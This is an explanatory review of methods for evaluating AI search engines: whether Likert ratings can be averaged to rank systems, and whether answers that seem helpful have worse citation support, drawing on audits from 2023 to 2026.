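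## Can the ratings be averaged and systems ranked by them?

Average ratings usually rank systems correctly when one is clearly better, but they are much less reliable when systems are close. Averaging treats the options on the scale as evenly spaced, an assumption researchers rarely defend. For current models, small samples and scores near the top of the scale probably cause more trouble than uneven spacing does.

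### What an average assumes

Ratings on an agreement item are ordinal, meaning the options have an order but no known distances between them. Agree is better than Neutral, and Strongly Agree is better than Agree. Coding the three options as 3, 4 and 5 also makes the two steps equal.

Eight answers average 4.5 if four are rated Agree and four Strongly Agree, or if seven are rated Strongly Agree and one Strongly Disagree. Anyone who ranks systems by the average treats these results as equally good, and so assumes that one answer at the bottom of the scale does exactly as much harm as four answers one option below the top.

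Ranking systems by their average rating assumes that the points on the scale are equally spaced, and a different spacing can reverse the ranking. Suppose system A always gets a 4, while system B gets a 5 half the time and a 2 half the time. The averages are 4.0 and 3.5, so A ranks first. But if raters value answers rated 2, 4 and 5 at 20, 40 and 100, A's answers average 40 and B's average 60. B ranks first whenever the difference in value between a 4 and a 5 is larger than the difference between a 2 and a 4.

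Some rankings hold whatever the size of the steps between options. To find them, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking for stochastic dominance. One system dominates another if, for every option, its share of ratings at that option or higher is at least as large as the other system's. In their invented example, 100 Marines and 100 students say how often they feel sad, from "never" (1) to "always" (5). The students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75, but 30 Marines choose "always", compared with 20 students. Neither group dominates, so a researcher who assigned "always" a high enough score would conclude that the Marines are sadder.

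Readers can make this check only if a paper gives the share of ratings at each option. Amidei and colleagues suggest reporting the median for a single item, since it doesn't depend on the distances between options. But medians are too coarse to separate good systems. YouChat and perplexity.ai both averaged above 4.5 for fluency in the audit, so more than half of each system's ratings were Strongly Agree, and both have a median of 5.

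Most researchers average the ratings anyway. In the review by Amidei and colleagues, 68 of the 85 papers with rating or Likert scales used statistics that assume equal steps between scale points, and only three gave a reason. Of the 37 papers with Likert scales, 31 used such statistics, although a later paper gives the figure as 31 of 38.

A "non-parametric" test doesn't assume that data follow a bell curve, but it can still assume equal steps between ratings. The popular Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, starts by subtracting one rating from another. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) examined 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction. Of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data, 319 assumed equal steps, and 154 of those were non-parametric.

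### Ratings as estimates of value

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) makes the fullest argument against averaging. It treats a system as what economists call a lottery, because a user who sends it a question gets one of many possible answers. A rating then estimates one answer's value to the rater, and the average rating estimates the expected value of the system's answers.

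This average shows which system a rater prefers only if the rater's preferences follow the four axioms of expected-utility theory:

- Completeness: for any two systems, the rater prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same share of a third system into both A and B does not change which one the rater prefers.

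Independence can easily fail. Suppose a company is choosing between two chatbots, A and B, that never produce offensive text, and it prefers A. If both began to insult one customer in a hundred, the company could use neither and would no longer care which was better, even though A would still have the higher average.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also show that rounding can reverse a ranking even when the steps are equal. They imagine a rater who values each answer between 0 and 5 and rounds up to the next whole number. Suppose system Y's answers are always worth 4.0, while X's are worth 3.1 half the time and 4.1 half the time. Y's answers are worth more on average, 4.0 compared with 3.6, but X gets the higher average rating, because its answers are rounded up to 4 and 5, which average 4.5, while Y's are all rated 4.

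Such a reversal is possible only when the true averages are less than one point apart, as they usually are for competing systems. It also requires rounding to shift the two averages by different amounts. If both systems' answers vary widely in value, rounding should raise their averages by similar amounts, so a reversal as large as this one is unlikely.

Combining scores from several raters is also a problem because people may use different parts of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. Researchers often try to correct for this by z-scoring, which subtracts each rater's average from their scores and divides the results by the spread of those scores. This helps with a rater who marks everything one point too high, but it shifts or stretches the whole scale, so equal steps between scores stay equal. If one person had rated both systems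 in the earlier example, A would still come first after z-scoring, even if that person valued A at 40 and B at 60.

Z-scoring also doesn't guarantee that two raters' scores mean the same thing, because the shapes of their score distributions may still differ. In an audit where workers rate different answers, it can remove real differences in quality, because a worker who received better answers would have the same average after rescaling as everyone else.

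According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, raters need to agree on the best and worst possible answers and on the score each of these gets. Researchers can arrange this for machine translation by showing every rater a correct and an incorrect translation. They can hardly do so for a question such as "What are the functions of fashion?", which has many excellent but very different answers.

### The story-writing experiment

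Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested averaging on stories written by people and by four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 model (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest). Ninety crowdworkers each read stories from all five sources for five prompts, rated them from 1 to 5, and estimated the percentage chance that one source was a better writer than another. The researchers expected each model to beat the next smaller one and people to beat ada. They expected people and davinci to tie, because an earlier study had found that readers could not tell davinci's stories from people's.

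| Comparison | Expected result | Difference in average rating | Estimated chance that the first is the better writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada and people | People better | −0.82 | 42% |
| babbage and ada | babbage better | +0.64 | 69% |
| curie and babbage | curie better | +0.32 (not significant) | 63% |
| davinci and curie | davinci better | +0.24 (not significant) | 57.5% |
| people and davinci | Tie | −0.39 | 54% (not significant) |

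The percentage estimates matched all five expectations, but the average ratings matched only two. Still, the ratings put all four models in the expected order, and two of the misses were differences in the expected direction that were not statistically significant. The difference between people and davinci was significant only at the lenient 10% level, and readers who can't tell who wrote a story may still prefer one kind of story.

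Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that their sample was large enough, because they calculated that their tests were almost certain to detect differences of the size they observed. But then the tests should have detected the differences between curie and babbage and between davinci and curie. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ratings are noisy more strongly than the claim that averaging them reverses rankings.

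### Ordinal regression

Researchers can use ordinal regression to analyse ratings without assuming equal steps between the options. The usual version assumes that each rater has an unobserved impression of an answer, which varies on a continuous scale. On a five-point item, four thresholds divide that scale into the five options. An impression above the highest threshold becomes Strongly Agree, one between the two highest thresholds becomes Agree, and so on.

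The model estimates the thresholds from the ratings. Suppose that 3% of one system's fluency ratings are Disagree, 4% Neutral, 35% Agree and 58% Strongly Agree, which gives an average of 4.48. If the impressions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, 3% of them are below −1.88, 7% are below −1.48 and 42% are below −0.20. These three values are the thresholds. The one between Strongly Disagree and Disagree is missing because nobody chose Strongly Disagree. The model allows unequal steps, and here Agree covers a range of 1.28 while Neutral covers only 0.40.

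The model represents a second system by keeping the same thresholds and shifting the bell curve. If that system's average impression were 0.2 higher, about 66% of its ratings would be Strongly Agree and its average rating would be 4.59. In practice, software estimates the thresholds and the shift together from the ratings.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, recommend also including terms for the rater and the item being rated. If each item is an answer to a question, the formula for the probability of option k is:

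P(rating = k) = Φ(threshold k − system − rater − question) − Φ(threshold k−1 − system − rater − question)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The first Φ is the probability of a rating of k or lower, and the second, which is subtracted, is the probability of a rating below k. The rater term is positive for a generous rater, and the question term is positive for a question whose answers tend to get high ratings. A fuller model also allows for raters who prefer a particular system's style.

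The audit's data suit this method fairly well, because each worker rated enough answers to show whether they were generous, and the systems received the same queries. The model could therefore correct for a generous worker who rated more of one system's answers.

Researchers can accidentally assume equal steps between ratings even with an ordinal model. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) uses ordinal regression with thresholds and a term for each participant, but the outcome is the rating of a language model's answer minus the rating of a human's. This subtraction treats a pair rated 5 and 4 the same as a pair rated 2 and 1, so it assumes equal steps before the model is fitted.

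### Do the two methods disagree?

When researchers analyse the same ratings both as ordinary numbers and with ordinal regression, the results often point the same way. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), raters scored how well labels fitted certain concepts. Labels from a language model averaged 3.98 and human labels 3.50. Treating the scores as ordinary numbers gave an estimated difference of 0.47 points. In the ordinal regression, the odds of a higher score were 2.38 times as great for the language model's labels.

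*Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) reports both kinds of analysis for ratings of video captions from 1 to 7. According to the paper, similar results can be expected because the ratings were not very lopsided and did not pile up at either end of the scale. Fluency ratings usually do pile up at one end, so this reasoning does not apply to them.

Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that treating ordinal ratings as ordinary numbers can produce false differences, hide real ones and reverse the order of two groups. In one example, analyzing two films' star ratings as numbers and as ordered categories led to opposite conclusions. This can happen when opinions are much more divided about one film than the other. Five stars is the limit however much someone loves the film, so enthusiastic viewers can't raise its average as much as disappointed ones lower it.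 They add that researchers cannot reliably detect such errors from the numerical analysis alone.

The best evidence on how much spacing matters comes from economics. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) ran experiments on how people use response scales and found that most departures from equal steps are small. They measure unevenness from 0, where all steps are equal, to 1, where a single step covers the whole scale. The earlier example's values of 20, 40 and 100 would score about 0.48 if options 1 and 3 were worth 0 and 30. Kaiser and Lepinteur call departures of about that size substantial, and they found that extreme ones are rare.

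They then reanalysed over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers, mostly on wellbeing. About 25% of the results changed direction under some plausible spacing, and about 60% did if any spacing was allowed. But among results significant at the 0.1% level, about 95% remained significant at the 5% level whatever the spacing. Results that had only just reached significance were highly sensitive to the spacing, as were comparisons of the sizes of two effects.

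If ratings of answers behave similarly, the audit's finding that YouChat scored higher than Bing Chat is probably reliable. The audit also found that the systems differed more in perceived utility (0.28 points between the highest and lowest) than in fluency (0.19). That finding is less certain because it compares the sizes of two gaps.

Ordinal regression is still the better default for close comparisons, and free software makes it practical. But it also requires an assumption, usually that impressions follow a bell curve. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that these models raise concerns very similar to those about averages. A ranking that holds under both averaging and ordinal regression, or that passes the check for stochastic dominance, deserves more confidence than one that depends on a single method.

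### How many answers does a comparison need?

Even a perfect scale can give misleading rankings if there are too few ratings. The table assumes that ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, with one rating per answer. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two systems' averages is then 1.96 × √(2/n), where n is the number of answers per system. If the observed difference is smaller than this margin, chance could easily explain it. The last column gives the true difference a study would detect 80% of the time.

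| Answers per system | 95% margin on the difference | True difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 1,450 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The 0.19-point fluency gap between YouChat and Bing Chat is well outside the margin with the audit's 1,450 queries, though it would be within the margin with only 100 answers per system. YouChat's leads over perplexity.ai, 0.08 for fluency and 0.06 for perceived utility, are borderline. The audit's ratings probably vary less than the table assumes, which would shrink the margin, but the 34 workers' rating habits make the ratings less independent, which would widen it.

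Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) looked at 117 comparisons of a new system with an older one, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of the experiments, raters judged 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three workers rate each of 100 items.

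Card and colleagues used several large sets of ratings to estimate how much items and workers vary, then simulated thousands of ratings. In the high-variance setting, which was typical of their data, the common design had too little statistical power unless the true difference was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This equals 0.8 points on a five-point scale, four times the fluency gap between YouChat and Bing Chat. Even in the low-variance setting, detecting a gap of 0.2 points on the five-point scale with 100 items took ten or more ratings per item.

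These requirements are stricter than the table's. By the table's formula, 300 independent ratings per system would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.23 points. But three ratings of the same answer are not independent, and neither are many ratings by the same worker, so the table is a best case for most studies.

Small studies have low power, so they can miss real differences between systems. When they do find a significant difference, it tends to be larger than the true one, because only an unusually large observed difference can pass the test. Sometimes it even favors the worse system. If a new system beats an old one by half a point in a study of 50 answers, its lead will probably be smaller in a larger study.

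Howcroft and Rieser repeated this kind of simulation with ordinal regression. They based it on six sets of ratings, including some of Card's and those Novikova and colleagues collected on restaurant descriptions. Ordinal regression was always more likely to detect a true difference than a model that assumes equal steps, especially when the difference was small or the ratings varied a lot. With 50 items, it did about as well as the other model did with 100.

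This probably overstates the benefit for real studies, because Howcroft and Rieser generated the simulated ratings with an ordinal model, so the data fit the assumptions of ordinal regression by design. Still, changing the analysis takes almost no extra work, while doubling the number of answers roughly doubles the work of rating. Howcroft and Rieser also recommend clearer instructions. When they collected new ratings of the restaurant descriptions with more detailed instructions, raters agreed more closely.

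### When nearly every answer gets a 4 or 5

Collecting more ratings does less to help rank systems when their scores are near the top of the scale, which researchers call a ceiling effect. A system rated Strongly Agree on every answer would beat YouChat's fluency score by only 0.41 points, so the scores of any two systems that write better than YouChat would have to differ within that range.

Differences between ratings shrink near the top of the scale. In the earlier threshold example, where the first system averaged 4.48, an improvement of 0.2 in the average impression raised the rating by 0.11 points. The same improvement adds less than 0.02 points for a system that averages 4.95 because it already gets Strongly Agree for about 96% of its answers. Ratings also vary less near the top, which offsets this a little, but the number of answers needed for the 95% margin to match the difference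 still rises from about 290 per system to about 1,100.

If raters mark Strongly Agree for both a good answer and a superb one, the two ratings are identical, and neither ordinal regression nor averaging can recover the difference in quality. A scale from 0 to 100 would have the same problem if raters gave most answers 100.

A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that directly tests whether fluency ratings still separate current models. Fluency questions are being used less for dialogue and summaries, which suggests that the ratings often don't. Steen and Markert dropped fluency for this reason in 2021.

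*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports experts' ratings of simulated counselling sessions on a scale from 1 to 5. A GPT model with a minimal setup scored lower on every measure than a GPT model and a Claude model that shared a different setup. The experts' ratings showed no significant difference between the two models with the shared setup. This doesn't prove a ceiling effect, because the ratings concerned counselling rather than fluency and the two models may have been equally good.

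Fluency ratings can still identify a system that writes badly, for example in a language for which it had little training data. To compare the best systems, researchers could choose queries that are harder to answer fluently, such as the table searches that lowered fluency in the audit. A short pilot would show whether enough answers fall below Strongly Agree to make the comparison worth paying for.

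## Do answers that seem helpful have worse citations?

In Liu and colleagues' audit of four search engines, the engines whose answers seemed more helpful had less accurate citations. But this finding is based on only four averages, and the pattern reverses when different kinds of query are compared within the same engine. Together with later studies, these results suggest that an answer's helpfulness rating is a poor guide to the quality of its citations.

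### The "according to" test

The audit's "according to" test comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023). A source P supports a statement s if a "generic hearer" would accept the sentence "According to P, s". Real raters stand in for this hearer, and they differ in what they already know and how strictly they apply the test.

Raters first have to work out what the statement means. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a user asks a chatbot what George Harrison's first solo album was and then asks how old he was when it came out. The chatbot replies, "he was 25 years old". A rater can't test that sentence alone because it doesn't identify the person or the date, so they have to expand it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

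Suppose the source is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The paragraph doesn't give his age when the album came out, but any reader can calculate it, so a statement that gives it passes.

Other inferences are more doubtful. Suppose a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a rater must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the statement is about the cinema versions. Careful raters could therefore disagree about whether the source supports the statement.

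The test measures support, not truth, and Rashkin and colleagues treat the quality of the source as a separate question.

### Recall, precision and F1

Liu and colleagues turn these judgements into two percentages for each system. Citation recall measures how much of what the system writes has full support:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need a source

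Citation precision measures how many of the citations are useful:

citation precision = (full + partial) / all citations

Here "full" is the number of citations that each fully support their statement. "Partial" is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations fully support it together and no single citation does.

A system could get high recall by citing every page on the internet for every sentence, but its precision would then be close to zero. It could get high precision by citing one safe fact and nothing else, but its recall would be low. To reward systems that do well on both, Liu and colleagues also calculate F1, an average that stays close to the lower of the two figures:

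F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here is an invented three-sentence answer about the Marsh Lane library:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "The library closes at 5 pm on Saturday and 6 pm on weekdays." | Saturday hours; weekday hours | Partial from each page, full from both together |
| "You can return books through a slot by the main door." | A history of the building that doesn't mention a slot | None |
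| "Parking is free after 4 pm." | None | None |

Only the opening-hours sentence has full support, so recall is 1/3. The answer has three citations, and the two for opening hours count because a reader needs both. Precision is therefore 2/3, and F1 is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 / (2/3 + 1/3) = 4/9, or about 0.44.

Small changes to the rules can change these figures a lot. Suppose the opening-hours sentence also cites a page that lists all the library's hours. This makes the answer easier to check, but the two partial citations no longer count, so precision falls from 2/3 to 1/4. In the human evaluation for their ALCE tests, Gao and colleagues count every citation that at least partially supports a fully supported sentence. Precision would be 3/4 under that rule, and also under the rule that Worledge and colleagues use, which counts a citation if it supports at least one claim in its sentence.

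Citation scores also depend on the unit being judged. Liu and colleagues judge whole sentences, so a sentence with one supported claim and one unsupported claim adds nothing to recall. A study that judged each claim separately would count one of the two as supported. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when they have the same name.

### The audit's citation results

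On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the statements that needed a source, and 74.5% of citations supported their statements. The averages for each system were very different:

| System | Perceived utility | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% | 70.9% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% | 70.6% |
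| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% | 18.9% |

YouChat often gave no citations, which explains most of its very low recall. Its recall also lowers the overall average considerably, since the other three systems averaged 65%. Those three had almost the same F1, but Bing Chat had few wrong citations and more unsupported statements than the other two.

Liu and colleagues call the overall figures unacceptably low for products with millions of users, especially since the answers look trustworthy. The cited pages do not fully support 48.5% of the statements, though some of these may be true.

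Recall also depended on the query. It averaged 58.5% for Google searches that have a passage-length answer on Wikipedia and 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how relevant the retrieved web pages are. If the search finds no page that answers the question, the model writes statements that none of the pages support.

### A correlation based on four systems

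The systems rank in nearly opposite orders on perceived utility and citation precision. Bing Chat had the lowest utility and the highest precision, and YouChat had the reverse. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of -0.96 between the two measures, where -1 would mean that precision falls in a straight line as utility rises.

That correlation is very strong, but it comes from only four pairs of averages. If utility and precision were unrelated, four random systems would still produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 4.5% of the time (p = 0.045).

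An approximate 95% interval for the correlation is even less reassuring, because it runs from almost exactly -1 to 0.07 and so just includes zero. The usual method converts the correlation r to z = artanh(r), which has a standard error of 1/√(n - 3), or 1 with four systems. The unrounded correlation of -0.955 becomes -1.89, and adding and subtracting 1.96 gives limits of -3.85 and 0.07. Converting these limits back to correlations gives the interval.

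The correlation was also the strongest of four that Liu and colleagues could have reported. These are the results for both ratings and both citation measures, calculated from the system averages:

| Pair of measures | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived utility and precision | -0.96 | 0.045 |
| Fluency and precision | -0.84 | 0.16 |
| Fluency and recall | -0.76 | 0.24 |
| Perceived utility and recall | -0.53 | 0.47 |

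All four correlations are negative, but removing just one system, YouChat, changes the correlation between utility and recall from -0.53 to +0.96. Among the other three systems, the more helpful a system's answers seemed, the more of its statements were fully supported by citations.

NeevaAI declined 22.7% of the queries, so its averages cover a different set of questions. A system that skips hard queries could look better than it is, although Liu and colleagues did not find that declining more queries led to better results. If NeevaAI had answered every query and averaged 4.40 for utility and 68% for precision, the correlation between the two would have been -0.73 instead of -0.96.

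The larger problem is that Liu and colleagues use system averages to draw a conclusion about individual answers. They conclude that the responses that seem more helpful are often the ones with more unsupported statements or inaccurate citations, but system averages can't show this. YouChat's answers could seem more helpful on average because of their friendlier style, even if its most helpful-seeming answers were also its best cited.

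The audit's own tables allow a partial check, because they list utility, precision and recall for each of the 12 sources of queries. Here are the correlations across those sources, calculated separately for each system:

| System | Utility and precision | Utility and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | +0.25 | +0.48 |
| NeevaAI | +0.37 | +0.31 |
| perplexity.ai | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| YouChat | +0.68 | +0.91 |

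All eight correlations are positive. With 12 points, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the figures for Bing Chat and NeevaAI could be due to chance. But none of the four systems shows the inverse relationship that appears when the systems are compared with one another.

The likely reason is that some queries are easier than others. If a web page directly answers the query, a search engine can write a helpful answer and cite that page. If no such page exists, both the answer and its citations are worse.

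These are still averages over 100 or 150 queries. A much better test would compare individual answers, which the released ratings and citation judgements would allow.

### Does copying explain it?

Liu and colleagues think the inverse relationship comes from copying. If a system copies a sentence from a web page and cites the page, the citation almost certainly supports the sentence, but the sentence may not answer the question. A system that writes more freely can keep to the question but may add claims its sources don't support.

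One example is the essay question "Is cooperation or competition the driving force guiding the evolution of society?" Ordinary search results for it are mostly about biological evolution. Bing Chat copied statements from such pages, so its citations were accurate but its answer was largely irrelevant. Across all the essay questions, Bing Chat averaged 88.8% for citation precision and 4.15 for utility, while YouChat averaged 51.1% and 4.53.

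To measure copying, Liu and colleagues compared each statement with the passages that raters had pasted in as supporting evidence. They used BLEU, which measures shared wording, and BERTScore, which compares meaning. Higher scores mean the statement is closer to the source.

| System | BLEU | BERTScore | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 44.1 | 78.8 | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 30.0 | 72.9 | 72.0% |
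| YouChat | 28.6 | 72.0 | 63.6% |
| perplexity.ai | 22.3 | 69.2 | 72.7% |

Both scores correlate with precision at 0.80, but with only four systems the p-value is 0.20. Bing Chat accounts for most of the pattern. Among the other three, perplexity.ai copied the least and had the highest precision. Copying could therefore plausibly explain Bing Chat's accurate citations and low utility, but it doesn't explain why YouChat's citations were worse than perplexity.ai's.

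Gao and colleagues showed more directly that copying can produce good citation scores and bad answers. When they used the top search result as the answer and cited that result, the citation scores were almost perfect, but the answers were far longer than human ones and scored badly on an automatic test of fluency. Using only the first two sentences of the result fixed the length but left out too much of the expected information.

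### Ratings that stay flat while citations get worse

Gao and colleagues had people judge both the citations and the helpfulness of answers from their three systems. In the table, ASQA is the set of ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5 is the set from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

| System | Recall, ASQA | Precision, ASQA | Recall, ELI5 | Precision, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 74.7% | 76.6% | 50.8% | 52.4% |
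| ChatGPT, best-cited of four answers | 79.3% | 81.9% | 59.7% | 60.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 51.6% | 51.5% | 13.4% | 19.2% |

Yet on each set of questions, the systems' utility ratings differed by at most 0.2 points, which was not significant. Vicuna should have scored highest for utility if worse citations went with more helpful-looking answers, or lowest by a clear margin if raters had noticed and minded the poor support. Neither happened, although a comparison of three systems could miss a modest effect.

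Keeping the best-cited of four ChatGPT answers raised recall by 4.6 points on ASQA and 8.9 points on ELI5 without a significant change in utility. At least for this model, citations could improve without making the answers seem less helpful.

Other results from ALCE do point to a trade-off, but it is between citations and correct content rather than apparent helpfulness. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the ELI5 questions from memory, then used a program to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. In the automatic tests, these answers contained 18.6% of the expected claims, compared with 12.0% when ChatGPT wrote from passages it had been given. But their citation recall was only 15.5%, compared with 51.1% for the answers written from passages.

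Gao and colleagues read the outputs and found that irrelevant passages easily distracted models that were given passages. Answers from memory were often correct but did not resemble any available passage closely enough to cite it. An answer can therefore be good but badly cited because it includes information from the model's memory that the search didn't find.

### From quotation to free writing

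Worledge and colleagues designed their study to test this kind of trade-off. They started with the same source passages for each query and produced five kinds of answer, each further from the original wording:

- a list of passages
- quotations joined into one answer
- a paraphrase of the quotations
- an "entailed" answer, which can shorten the material and draw conclusions but can't add claims
- an "abstractive" answer, which can add claims of its own

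They added answers from Google Gemini and GPT-4 answers with citations found afterwards. Crowdworkers judged all seven kinds of answer on 480 queries, including Google searches and medical questions.

Perceived utility and fluency rose as the answers moved away from quotation, but citation coverage (Worledge and colleagues' term for recall) fell to 43.4% for the GPT-4 answers and 15.0% for Gemini. Worledge and colleagues report that utility increased by over 200%. They presumably rescaled the ratings, since on the raw scale of 1 to 3 even a rise from the lowest mark to the highest is an increase of exactly 200%.

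This is better evidence of a trade-off than the audit's, because five of the seven kinds of answer used the same sources and the same underlying model. However, coverage fell partly because the instructions for abstractive answers required GPT-4 to add information beyond the quotations, and the added claims had no source to cite.

Some of the gain in utility came with little or no loss of support. One query was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer listed facts about each film and director, and left the reader to work out the answer. The entailed answer began with "No" and named an Argentine and a British director. It was shorter and more useful, and the same sources supported it.

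Citation precision also stayed between 95% and 100% for all five kinds of answer that were written from quotations chosen beforehand. Worledge and colleagues conclude that choosing the evidence first reduces the trade-off that Liu and colleagues saw. Precision was significantly lower for GPT-4 and Gemini, which found some or all of their citations after writing the answer. Worledge and colleagues examined 28 faulty Gemini citations and found that 75% led to passages that shared keywords with the sentence but didn't support it.

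Gemini's answers and the entailed answers had similar fluency and utility, but Gemini's coverage was over 80% lower. Readers could hardly have detected this difference from how useful the answers seemed. Workers also took longer to check the sources of more freely written answers, needing up to three times as long for a sentence from a GPT-4 answer as for one from a quoted answer.

### Fluency and attribution

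In *Characterizing Attribution and Fluency Tradeoffs for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2023), Aksitov, Chang and colleagues looked for a similar trade-off with fluency. They expected a model to write worse when it was made to keep to its evidence. They tested three sizes of Google's PaLM model on 100 conversations, varying the evidence, the instructions and the randomness of the output.

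The larger models did much better on both fluency and attribution, so the two were higher together across models, contrary to what the audit's results for its four systems suggest.

Aksitov and colleagues found a trade-off only when they fixed some limit. In one experiment, they kept the total amount of input roughly constant, so every extra piece of evidence replaced part of the earlier conversation. As they added evidence, replies became better supported but less sensible, because the input no longer included what the user had been discussing.

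They also had the model write seven replies to each conversation and kept the one with the best automatic scores. With this method, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, matched the ordinary results of the largest, with 540 billion. As with ALCE's best-of-four answers, extra computation improved support without an obvious loss elsewhere.

In this study, "fluency" is a score for whether a reply makes sense in its conversation, which is closer to coherence than to good writing. Programs produced most of the scores. People rated only 400 replies, which Aksitov and colleagues used to develop and check the automatic scores.

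### Where citation support stands now

The systems in these studies are long out of date. More recent audits suggest that citations still don't reliably support the answers, but how often they do depends heavily on the product, the questions and the method.

*DeepTRACE*, a 2025 audit of AI search engines and "deep research" agents (systems that search the web at length and write a report), found that large fractions of their statements were not supported by the sources they listed. The website BroBible, citing New Scientist, reports that 23% of claims were unsupported for Bing Chat, 31% for You.com and Perplexity, and 47% for GPT-4.5.

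In the 2023 audit, the corresponding shares of statements without full support were 41% for Bing Chat, 31% for perplexity.ai and 89% for YouChat, You.com's chatbot. You.com has probably improved a great deal, since differences in method can't easily explain a drop from 89% to the 31% in *DeepTRACE*. The other comparisons are less certain because the methods differed. *DeepTRACE* used a language model to help judge support and compared statements with all the sources an answer listed, whereas the 2023 audit counted only the citations attached to each sentence.

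The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Fortune (2025) reports that more than 60% of the answers were wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the tools also invented links, and paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. The test shows that the tools were bad at identifying sources, but it did not measure how often a cited page fails to support a claim.

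### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

The most extensive recent evidence is about AI Overviews, the written answers that Google shows above its search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages cited for it.

The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They conflicted with 4.1%, and the text that the researchers could retrieve from them did not address another 7.0%. Support was largely unrelated to the credibility of the sources, so citing more credible websites would not be enough to fix the problem.

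Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support when they sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. After correcting for errors by the program that judged support, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head. Google's overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

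The overviews contained 24,060 statements, of which 12,175 had citations that the program could check and about 5,000 were factual claims without a citation. If the cited pages supported 56.7% of the checkable statements, citation recall across these two groups was roughly 40%. This is lower than the 51.5% in the 2023 audit, but long health questions are probably harder to answer from web pages than most of that audit's queries.

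One study found 11% of claims unsupported and the other found 43% of cited statements unsupported, for the same product in the same year, and this difference is hard to explain. Trending searches are often about news that many pages cover, while half of the health questions were at least 31 words long and some described a whole case. Splitting sentences into separate claims also tends to raise the share with support. Agnoli and colleagues used a program that was stricter than people, but they had already corrected for this.

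Overviews were also less likely to cite anything when a poor answer could do more harm. Agnoli and colleagues classed questions by this risk and found no citations in 6.4% of overviews for low-risk questions and 17.6% of those for high-risk questions.

The health audit also tested whether overviews with better citation support were more accurate. Doctors had listed what a good answer to each question should include or avoid, and a language model graded the overviews against these lists. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the overview's statements, so readers can't treat good citations as a sign that medical advice is correct.

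### Deep research and the missing ratings

Deep research agents have more time to find and check sources, but citations are still one of their weakest points. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes DRACO, a test of 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity. The agents did worst on citation quality, where the best system scored 65%, and factual accuracy, where it scored 68%.

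Several agents often work on the same report, and errors can enter as one passes its notes to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces each unsupported sentence to the agent that introduced the error. Fixes based on this analysis raised citation recall by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7, without reducing the quality of the reports. This is further evidence that systems can cite better without writing worse answers.

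A search found no citation audit from 2025 or 2026 in which people also rated how fluent or helpful the same answers seemed. It is therefore unclear whether people would notice the improvement, or whether the earlier audit's inverse relationship or the flat ratings in ALCE would appear with current systems.

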